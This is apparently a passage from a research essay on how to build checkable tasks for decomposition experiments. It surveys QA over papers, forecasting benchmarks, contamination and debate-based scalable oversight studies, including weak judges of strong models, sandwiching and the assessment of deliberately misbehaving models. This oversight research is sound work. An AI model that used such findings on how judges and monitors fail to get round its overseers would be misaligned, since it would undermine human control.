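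A tree can also find the paragraphs without keyword search, which ranks a correct passage first for only 22.7% of Qasper questions. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026) divides Qasper papers into an average of just 24 pieces, so a fixed program can ask the question about every piece.

Such a program has more trouble with unanswerable questions, because each piece gives a worker another chance to report an answer that isn't there. If each worker wrongly reports an answer 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report from 24 pieces is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. In Ought's adherence task, missed answers fell from 51 to 18, but false answers where there were none to find rose from 6 to 12. An experimenter should therefore include unanswerable questions and report the score on them separately.

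Recent models are good at this kind of search. For *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related field wrote questions that require finding and reading one particular source. Other experts reviewed the questions over several rounds. GPT-5.2 Pro, which is about a year old, has the best scores on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, with 85% for research papers and 93% for clinical trials. In a June 2026 rerun reported on the *LABBench2* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, the standard GPT-5.2 scored 80% on the research paper questions, not counting nine that the grading model refused to score.

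Models can't answer most of these questions from memory. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered only 17.6% of 91 questions from an earlier version of the research-paper test without looking anything up. For questions about tables, most of the difficulty is in finding the paper and the right table in it. The best scores on the leaderboard are 95% when the model receives the table, 88% when it receives the paper, and 70% when it has to find the paper first.

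A low score doesn't show that a task needs composition either. The best model gets only 37% on questions about supplementary files, and Laurent and colleagues suspect this is largely because the files come in so many formats. Splitting a question among more workers wouldn't help them read those formats.

### Questions that need several sections or several papers

A question about adherence can require composition when passages in a paper conflict. One of Ought's prompts uses a study of malaria prevention in which health workers asked caregivers whether they had given children their tablets. The reported adherence was very high, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers call it implausible because interviews had revealed that some families still had tablets left. A worker who answers from the reported figure alone will be wrong despite having good evidence, so somebody has to ask whether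 there is any reason to doubt the figure.

Judging whether participants could recognise a placebo also requires more than one section. One section may describe identical pills, while another reports that most people in the treatment group guessed correctly which pills they had. Checking a paper's conclusion requires several sections too, because a worker has to compare the claim with the results and with the number of people who dropped out. Because the passages are marked, it is easy to check that no single one answers such a question.

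Some newer collections have many questions of this kind, but language models wrote them. *ResearchQA* (2026) includes questions that combine distant sections of a paper, and reports that these were the hardest to generate well. *LitTraceQA* (2026) links each question to a set of papers and tests whether models can answer without those papers. Experts would have to check a sample from each collection before anyone relied on its answer key.

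Systematic reviews, in which a panel of experts gathers and assesses all the studies on a question, provide a ready-made answer key. Laurent and colleagues used 100 reviews to ask models why a panel had excluded a particular study. The best model scored 90%, but the reviews are public, so a model with web access could look up the panel's reason. A study may also have several faults, and the panel may have mentioned only one.

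For a decomposition experiment, the root question could be whether trials with a convincing placebo found a smaller effect than the others. Workers would have to decide what makes a placebo convincing, apply the same standard to every paper, and compare the results. The review's assessments of individual trials would help the experimenter find where a tree went wrong. The experimenter would need a review published after the workers' training cutoff, and would have to keep it from them. Twenty papers of PeerQA's average length come to only about 240,000 tokens, so the experimenter would again have to limit how much each model in a tree can read. People with 15 minutes each would not need such a limit, because they could not read all the papers in that time.

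## Product judgments, factual claims and forecasts

The answer key for a systematic review comes from an expert panel's judgment, and many everyday questions also have no better key than someone's judgment. Someone who wants to know which dishwasher to buy, or whether a politician's claim is true, usually relies on a person who has looked into it carefully. Forecasts, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates, get a definite answer, but only later. People want help with questions like these far more often than they want spam messages counted, but an experimenter who uses them has to accept an answer key that is partly opinion or wait for the answer.

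### Which dishwasher would the tester choose?

"Which dishwasher is better?" has no correct answer until someone specifies who is choosing. An experimenter can fix this by asking which of two dishwashers a particular tester would recommend to a family of four after using both for a month. The tester's verdict is then correct by definition. It can reflect things nobody thought to measure, such as racks that are awkward to load, but a tester with different tastes might choose differently.

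Laboratory measurements of a dishwasher's noise, water use and leftover food don't depend on taste, and a second laboratory can repeat them. However, if one machine is quieter and the other cleans better, no measurement shows which matters more. Buyers' satisfaction after three years reflects whether the machine breaks down, which a month of testing rarely reveals. But most buyers have owned only one of the two machines, and those who paid more may expect more. A tester could prefer one dishwasher while buyers are happier with the other, and neither would be mistaken. The experimenter should therefore choose the reference in advance, because after a disappointing result it would be easy to switch to one that makes the result look better.

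Nobody appears to have published a completed decomposition experiment on product judgments. Ought's film-review trees come closest, but their judges had to decide what a reviewer thought, not whether the film was good. With products, workers would have to weigh different qualities against each other. They can research noise, cleaning and repairs separately, but someone has to decide how much noise matters in a kitchen that opens onto the living room. If the tester also scores each machine on each point, the experimenter can see whether the workers got the facts wrong or weighed them differently from the tester.

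Before running any trees, the experimenter should check how often a worker who sees only brand names and prices picks the tester's choice. Having a second tester repeat the comparison would show how high a score to expect. If the two testers agree on 80% of pairs, a tree that matches the first tester on 80% has done as well as the second tester. The tester must also keep the verdicts unpublished until the experiment is over.

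### One researcher's verdicts on a book

*Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment on the prediction platform Foretold that used one person's verdicts as the answer key. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain before the Industrial Revolution had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe. No official source settles such a claim, so forecasters predicted the probability she would give each claim after about 45 minutes of research. She then spent six hours researching eight of the claims, which the organisers picked at random. The forecasters didn't know which claims would be picked, so they had a reason to take all ten seriously.

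The average prediction of 19 people interested in forecasting scored about as well as giving a true claim a 70% chance. Van Nostrand had made her own estimates before her research, spending three minutes on each claim, and they scored about as badly as giving a true claim a 5% chance. A group of online crowdworkers did equally badly, but they didn't know who would judge the claims. The organisers suspect that much of the forecasters' advantage came from being less certain than Van Nostrand had been at first.

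The forecasters' time cost about 20% more than hers. According to the companion article, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, they produced a little over 70% as much information per unit of cost as she did. That calculation treats her verdict as the truth. She later spent three more hours on each of two claims and came to similar conclusions, so she was consistent, but she could still have been wrong.

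The verdicts and predictions also weren't independent. Before judging, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, from which the organisers had removed the probabilities and general opinions. If the forecasters overlooked an important source, she may have overlooked it too, and the agreement between her verdicts and their predictions would look like accuracy. In a decomposition experiment, the expert should see nothing the workers wrote. Foretold's forecasters didn't split the claims into parts, and they judged only eight. The experiment is therefore mainly useful as a model of how to get an answer key for questions that have no official answer.

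### ThinkAgain and the missing benefit of time

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), a report from Ought and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an experiment called ThinkAgain. The researchers wanted to predict people's careful judgments from their quick ones. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true, then revised it as they got more time.

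Some statements came from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, such as the claim that a congressman "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants". Volunteers had 30 seconds for a first answer, then another 90 seconds, then another six minutes, and could search the web. The other statements were Fermi comparisons, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. For these, volunteers had 15 seconds, then one minute, then three minutes, and could not look anything up. More than 800 people gave about 26,500 judgments.

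Answers improved with time, but less than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and the final answers were still poor. One of their prediction methods assumed that every volunteer would give the correct answer with complete confidence, so its average squared error equals the volunteers' own. After the full eight minutes with a search engine, this error was 0.242 for political statements and 0.216 for Fermi comparisons, barely better than the 0.25 the volunteers would have got by answering 50% every time. Squared error heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the volunteers may have leaned towards the right answer more often than these figures suggest.

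The floor is therefore low, as a decomposition experiment requires, but nobody measured a ceiling. PolitiFact's verdict is itself a slow expert judgment, as Evans and colleagues point out, and another fact-checker with a full day might not reach the same one. An experimenter who reused these statements would need to measure how often such fact-checkers agree with PolitiFact, and would have to stop workers from finding the published verdicts.

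The data were also disappointing for their original purpose. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, so Evans and colleagues couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. On the political statements, the best prediction method used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person answering. Ought later wrote that the project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for relatively little scientific gain. The report recommended choosing tasks that need more research and on which a little extra work reliably gives a slightly better answer. This is good advice for decomposition too, because a tree can hardly benefit from extra work that doesn't help a single person.

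### What judges believed beforehand

People often have opinions about political and scientific claims before an experiment begins. Rahman and colleagues studied their effect in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. They judged each claim before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy.

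| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

According to the paper's summary, debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures are the differences between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and the second is not statistically significant. Compared with the judges' initial answers, debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Without the initial answers, an experimenter could easily have concluded that debate works three times as well on people with mainstream views.

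The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy. A person's general view of the pandemic is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will correctly judge a claim such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, so the experimenter has to ask about the specific claim. Asking also shows who changed their mind and in which direction. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant contradicted them.

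Carro and colleagues had judges read debates about little-known technologies, and chose questions on which a false general belief would lead to specific mistakes. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. They collected 507 human judgments under five conditions. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one condition, in which individual judges answered the same question before and after a debate. The percentages imply about 92 judges, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards.

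The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges started below 50%. If the debate had confused them into guessing, their accuracy would also have risen, to about 50%. If 92 people guessed, their accuracy would be at least as far from 50% as these judges' final accuracy about 18% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that debate weakened false beliefs than that it led people to the truth. A confidence-weighted group vote after the debate did somewhat better, at 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

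Results for model judges were mixed. Most of the models already knew the topics, which were obscure to people, so there was little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that could be chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones, so its average hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20% with false beliefs. A model that follows such an instruction is playing a role, so these results may not apply to one that learned something false in training.

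Voting can't correct a false belief shared by the workers in a tree, so the experimenter should ask each worker for a first answer to the root question. Because people may defend an answer once they have given it, it would be safer to ask only half of them and check that both halves end up equally accurate.

### Scoring forecasts

Events supply the answers to forecasting questions, and the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that don't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.163. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

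If an event's real chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The second term comes from randomness that no forecaster can remove. For an event with a real chance of 80%, even an ideal forecaster scores 0.16 on average. The best achievable average score is therefore above 0, but nobody knows exactly what it is. Experimenters have to use the best available forecasts in its place, such as prediction-market prices or predictions by superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records.

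This luck also keeps the gap between floor and ceiling small. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight recent models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The best, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.209 from memory and 0.173 when it could search. If these are the floor and the ceiling, a tree that recovers half the gap improves the score by only 0.018. Detecting that improvement would take roughly 550 questions, assuming the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions.

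ForecastBench avoids contamination by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from regularly updated data such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

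The leading system, from Cassi AI, partly decomposes its questions. It generates subquestions and search queries, collects recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. The institute doesn't report a score for the system without subquestions, so it's unclear how much they contribute.

On market questions, a forecaster can also do well by copying the market price. Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that 442 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. A decomposition experiment should therefore include a worker who only repeats the price, or use questions without a market.

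### Events after the training cutoff

Waiting months for results makes it hard to improve a method by trial and error. The usual remedy is a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events that occurred after its training data ends. If the data extends later than the experimenter thinks, it may include the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 Federal Reserve statement. A forecaster at the time had to infer from the statement whether inflation would rise, but a model trained on later text can draw on reports that it did.

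Developers' stated cutoff dates are only a rough guide to where a model's training data ends. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. It replied that it had no information about a meeting. When told that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. Using only questions about events after a model's release is safer, but leaves few questions for the newest models.

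The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose a 2025 test includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question already has an answer can deduce that it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had this kind of problem. The remedy is to keep only questions that could have been settled either way by the time of the test.

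Search results are another risk. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic.

Wang and colleagues limited this risk by taking half of the search results from an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. A model that was given neither the question nor the answer screened the other half and removed pages with later information. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 (0.5%) that the first had wrongly let through. The risk is low for one worker, but if 50 workers in a tree each open four such pages, the chance that at least one page contains later information is about 60%. Most of these pages won't reveal the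 answer, but a worker who finds one that does can pass the answer up the tree without anyone noticing. The experimenter should therefore record every page the workers open and check those used in the most successful forecasts.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten such rules. One requires that the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, equal the chance of both. Models that broke the rules less tended to have better Brier scores, and for some rules the correlation exceeded 0.9. The checks are especially useful for distant events, and the paper includes 3,000 checks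 for questions about 2028.

Consistency checks are only a partial substitute for outcomes, because a forecaster who is certain that the wrong candidate will win can be perfectly consistent. A tree can also pass some checks automatically. If it estimates the chance that a drug is approved by multiplying the chance that the company applies by the chance of approval after an application, the three numbers are always consistent. For a meaningful test, the experimenter has to ask the same workers directly about approval in a separate tree.

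Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to satisfy certain consistency rules. The adjusted forecasts followed those rules more closely, but they didn't improve on other consistency rules and were no more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had a language model reconcile related forecasts without special training. The reconciled forecasts were perfectly consistent, but their Brier score was 4% worse than the original forecasts' score.

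Yuan and colleagues got better results with a method that resembles a small tree. For each ForecastBench question, a model wrote several related questions, such as ones about the opposite outcome, alternatives, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 researched each one separately. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and gave a final probability. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the smaller model saw only the forecasts, the improvement was 2.7%, so the reasoning helped more than the forecasts did.

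Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts of the original question gave a 6.6% improvement, so much of the benefit didn't require related questions. The smaller model had also trained on the outcomes of past questions, which the averaging didn't use. To find out what the related questions contribute, an experimenter could train the smaller model the same way on several independent answers to the original question, with the reasoning behind each, and compare the results.

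## Trading off checkable answers, naturalness and difficulty

A decomposition experiment needs tasks that have checkable answers, are difficult for one bounded worker, and resemble natural questions. No task tried so far fully meets all three requirements. People care about the answers to forecasting questions, but it usually takes weeks or months for events to settle them. A program can determine the correct answers to thousands of questions about spam messages in seconds, but hardly anyone wants to know those answers.

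### Why the demands conflict

Answer keys are easiest to produce with a program. But workers can often copy the program's procedure as an obvious way to split the task. For example, OOLONG's program adds up labels, so workers only have to label the texts and add up the results. Mathematics is partly an exception, because a short program can depend on an idea that is hard to find.

Answer keys take more work to write for harder questions, because whoever writes the key has to overcome the same difficulty as the workers. If a question takes 12 hours of reading, the key's writer has to do that reading too. Experimenters who select the questions that workers get wrong also select questions with wrong keys.

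People tend to ask natural questions because nobody has given them a reliable answer. An experimenter can get a checkable answer by replacing "Which dishwasher is better?" with "Which dishwasher would this tester recommend?", but that is a slightly different question. A strong model working alone can now answer many natural questions about a document, so the experimenter has to hide most of the document from each worker to keep the task difficult, which also makes it less natural.

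### The tasks compared

Bertsch and colleagues faced a similar problem when they designed OOLONG. In a table, they compared it with other long-text tests on whether the inputs and questions are realistic, the relevant text resembles the irrelevant text around it, the test requires several steps of reasoning and work with numbers, a model must use the full input, and answers are easy to score. No test fully met every criterion. Summarising real documents is realistic and uses the full input, but summaries are hard to score. OOLONG's synthetic questions are easy to score, but their inputs aren't realistic.

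The table below has some different columns because contamination and whether a task has an obvious split matter more in a decomposition experiment, and work with numbers matters less. The costs cover only the answer key, and the naturalness ratings are rough.

| Task | Source of answers | Cost per answer | Natural? | Where the information is | Contamination risk | Obvious split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
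| Film and music reviews | One or two readers | A few minutes' reading | Partly | Often one paragraph | High if published | Not for tone |
| Short stories (QuALITY) | Several untimed readers | $9.10 | Partly | Usually a paragraph or two | High | For search only |
| Recent novels (NoCha) | People who had already read them | $3.33 per pair of claims | Partly | Whole book for about half | Low at first | By chapter, but not the follow-up questions |
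| Synthetic counting (OOLONG) | Program | Almost nothing | No | Everywhere | Low | Yes |
| Game transcripts (OOLONG) | Fans' records | Nothing extra | Mostly | One or many episodes | Low when tested | No |
| Fermi estimates | Measurements, statistics or other estimates | Minutes to hours | Mostly | Workers must supply it | High for old questions | Often |
| Contest mathematics and programming | Known solution or formal check | Almost nothing for existing problems | Partly | In a short problem statement | High for old problems | Not for hard problems |
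| Scientific papers | Experts | About $17 in one collection | Yes | One or several sections | Varies | For search only |
| Product judgments | A tester's verdict | Weeks of testing | Yes | Spread over several qualities | Low if unpublished | For facts, not for weighing them |
| Factual claims | An expert's research | About 45 minutes in one experiment | Yes | Many sources | High if published | Rarely |
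| Forecasts | Later events | Little work, long wait | Yes | Many sources | None before the event | Sometimes |

Some of the more natural tasks, such as the game transcripts and NoCha, took little effort to build because people had already done the work for another reason. Experimenters who look for such work can avoid part of the conflict between naturalness and effort. However, people often publish this work, and models may then learn the answers in training.

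The last column matters most for factored cognition, because only tasks without an obvious split test whether workers can find one. Several of those tasks have doubtful answer keys, since readers disagree about tone and experts disagree about claims. Game transcripts and new contest problems are useful exceptions because their keys are fairly reliable.

### Hidden information and superior ability

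The debates about hidden stories relied on an information gap between judge and experts, while exam questions that everyone can see create a skill gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each and two possible answers per question.

Three tasks had an information gap: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the debaters received an expert's explanation of the correct answer. In these, the judge saw only the quotes that the debaters chose from the text. The judge and debaters had the same information in five other tasks, which covered exam questions, common misconceptions, school mathematics, logic puzzles and the original GPQA questions. The ninth task had college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

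Kenton and colleagues tested debate, consultancy and direct answering. In direct answering, the judge gets no help and, where there is an article, answers either with or without reading it. They also tested open versions of debate and consultancy. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose that answer.

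The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also one of the four models that served as judges. The table shows how debate changed the judges' accuracy compared with answering directly without the article.

| Judge | Information gap | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No improvement | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
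| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and there was no skill gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the debaters. The one significant improvement without hidden text is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate had no effect on any of the four judges and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images either.

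Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The open versions are a fairer comparison. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model preferred the correct answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would do well. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. If the judgments are used to train a model, accepting wrong answers may be worse than rejecting right ones, because training would reinforce the model's mistakes.

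### Is hiding text a fair substitute?

Every judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did best when it read the article, so even the weakest judge could use the information directly, and the debate only restored part of what the experimenter had withheld. By contrast, giving someone a full proof doesn't help if they can't follow it.

Kenton and colleagues studied 24 mistakes by their strongest judge. Twelve came from logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. The other twelve came from the questions about misconceptions. In six of those the question itself was ambiguous, so the mistakes may have been partly due to the answer key.

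The two versions of GPQA show how hiding text can change what a task tests. Answering a hard physics question takes knowledge and reasoning, but once the debaters have an expert's explanation of the answer, the judge mainly needs the right quote from it. Software also guarantees that the quote is genuine, whereas a person supervising a more capable AI system may have no such guarantee about what it tells them.

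Sometimes, though, an expert's ability produces something that works like a quote. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiment, a critic could name an input on which a proposed program would fail. Finding such an input takes skill, but a weaker judge can check it. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Hiding a text is a reasonable substitute for an expert's superior ability to find things that others can easily verify, but a poor substitute for better judgment.

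With a skill gap, an experimenter can also test whether judges learned something they can apply elsewhere. Carro and colleagues had some people read a debate about one aspect of a technology and then answer a question about another aspect. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers, but the increase was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0).

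Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call an information gap a poor proxy for a capability gap. They used multiple-choice versions of expert-level questions from GPQA, *Humanity's Last Exam* and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one was right, then had weaker models judge them.

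In their method, the two strong models look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the whole discussion. Averaged over all conditions, the results were:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
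| Always choosing the answer of the better strong model | 64.6% |

The judge alone had to choose from all the options, while the debate narrowed the choice to two. Picking one of those two at random would score 50%, so the debates did not appear to help these judges. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed almost nothing. When the strong models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often two strong models settle on the right answer. One pair often settled on the wrong answer to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, and judges scored about 19 points higher when given that pair's two independent arguments instead.

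None of these experiments used a tree of isolated workers, so they are only indirect evidence about factored cognition.

### Questions that stay fuzzy

A more general objection is that having a checkable answer makes a task unlike the questions that matter. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts agree on what counts as success. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus, but on others people's judgment is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and an answer key written by leading experts would probably have included it.

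Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Researchers can't find out by deploying a possibly dangerous system and watching what it does, so they have to judge what indirect evidence implies. They could practise on crisp tasks, but they can't measure whether the skill carries over to this fuzzy one without a reliable way to score it. Likewise, in a decomposition experiment, a tree's score on counting messages doesn't show whether it is good at assessing safety.

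Splitting the question doesn't necessarily remove the fuzziness. One part of a safety assessment might be judging how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model is to a much larger model. Experts may disagree about this even when they consider it on its own.

Workers can also make mistakes when they combine the parts. Suppose a worker thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then receives ten studies that each double the odds in favour of safety. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and the studies provide no evidence. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 5%, or 50 times higher. Isolation could make workers more likely to treat such studies as independent, because a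 worker who receives ten short conclusions may never learn what they have in common. Counting tasks can't reveal this weakness, because workers combine the answers by adding them.

Bowkis and colleagues also give the main reply to their argument, which is that decomposition can still help if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if some parts remain fuzzy. They consider it an open question how often this is true of AI safety research.

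However, the parts may have to be much easier than the whole question. Suppose one person judges the whole question correctly 60% of the time, and a tree splits it into five parts that must all be right. If workers judge each part correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree gets all five right only 59% of the time. At 95% per part, it gets them all right 77% of the time. An experimenter should therefore measure accuracy on the parts as well as on the whole question.

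To test methods for fuzzy questions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, and research projects whose results came out after a model's training cutoff. These are good compromises, but the need for an answer key still limits them. Keeping only the questions experts agree on removes the fuzziest ones, and completed research may have a known result whose significance is still disputed.

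They also suggest having models predict correlated events, which would test how well a tree combines evidence. Suppose a party has an even chance in each of five states. Five isolated workers could each estimate the chance in their own state correctly, but multiplying their answers would give a 3% chance of winning all five. If the polls tend to be wrong in the same direction everywhere, the real chance is much higher. Later events would provide the answer key, although the experimenter would need many such sets of questions.

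### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who cited Ought's Relay experiment as evidence against factored cognition, doubts that people can split most problems well. He accepts that some split easily, as in production lines and markets for interchangeable parts. But he thinks people are bad at finding good new splits, and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people will have seen this. A plan to make AI safe through decomposition would have to split a very large number of subproblems, and missing something crucial when splitting even one could ruin the result.

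Wentworth makes a similar argument about sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get expert-level work from a more knowledgeable model. He expects one person who knows both the law and what a contract should achieve to write a much better contract than a lawyer and a business owner working together. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he thinks they still have no general solution.

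His view of Relay, in which people worked on programming problems in 10-minute turns, comes partly from a participant who told him that the notes were mostly useless. People kept repeating work, the participant said, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Another participant, in a comment on *solving math problems by relay*, compares Relay to returning to one's own unfinished work. Without good notes on what to do next, one loses time working out what has already happened. This account is less discouraging because people can learn to write better notes.

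Wentworth presented his argument as deliberately one-sided, and other researchers disputed it:

- **Shared goals.** Employees have different interests, and many economic theories trace the inefficiency of organisations to that. Copies of one model might have no such conflicts. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 well-meaning people still had trouble coordinating, because it is hard to pass on the right information.
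- **Reusable procedures.** Training every employee in an elaborate way of working is expensive, but a procedure developed for one model works for all its copies. Wentworth accepted this point and said that testing such procedures on people should be a priority.
- **Size.** Repeated training could approximate a tree far larger than any human organisation. Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow. A large tree might also favour persuasive messages over correct ones, because workers choose what to pass upwards.
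- **Successful companies.** Companies keep hiring, so extra people must be useful. Wentworth replied that this doesn't show a group can succeed when nobody does a large part of the work.

Relay does little to settle the dispute, because its result can't be strong evidence for either side if both expected it. Before the first game, one of Wentworth's critics predicted that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long if split into 10-minute pieces, and that somebody might ignore the notes and solve an easier one alone. This critic was nonetheless more hopeful than Wentworth about decomposition in general.

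Companies are better evidence, but they differ from trees in ways that could support either side. Employees can talk to each other, and another sceptic argued that engineering teams depend on this. In his experience, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, which only someone who understood both would notice. Isolated workers would find such fixes even harder to spot. On the other hand, few companies have tried to write down everything a newcomer needs for a 15-minute task, so their difficulties don't show that it can't be done.

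Wentworth and his critics would both expect a tree to succeed when the split is already known, so only tasks without an obvious split can settle their dispute. Wentworth complained that two papers often taught to newcomers got fair results by choosing tasks that are easy to split and supplying the split themselves. Researchers still don't know how common obvious splits are, and the 2026 paper *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls it an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed. Some are looking for methods that don't need a split. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists who can't identify the right answer rule out wrong ones within their own field.

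### What success and failure would show

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under each hypothesis. Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 30% chance that a method can find useful splits for problems that nobody has shown it how to split. The table uses invented but plausible chances of success on three tasks.

| Task | Chance of success if the method works | Chance of success if it doesn't | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
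|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard natural task, small untrained group | 10% | 0.5% | 90% | 28% |
| Same task, well-trained group | 60% | 2% | 93% | 15% |
| Easy synthetic task | 99% | 90% | 32% | 4% |

An untrained group will probably fail at a hard natural task whether or not the method works, so failure lowers the experimenter's belief that it works only from 30% to 28%. Success raises that belief to 90%. Nearly any competent tree will succeed at the easy synthetic task, so success is weak evidence for the method, but failure suggests that something is badly wrong. Before concluding that, the experimenter should rule out trivial causes, such as answers in the wrong format.

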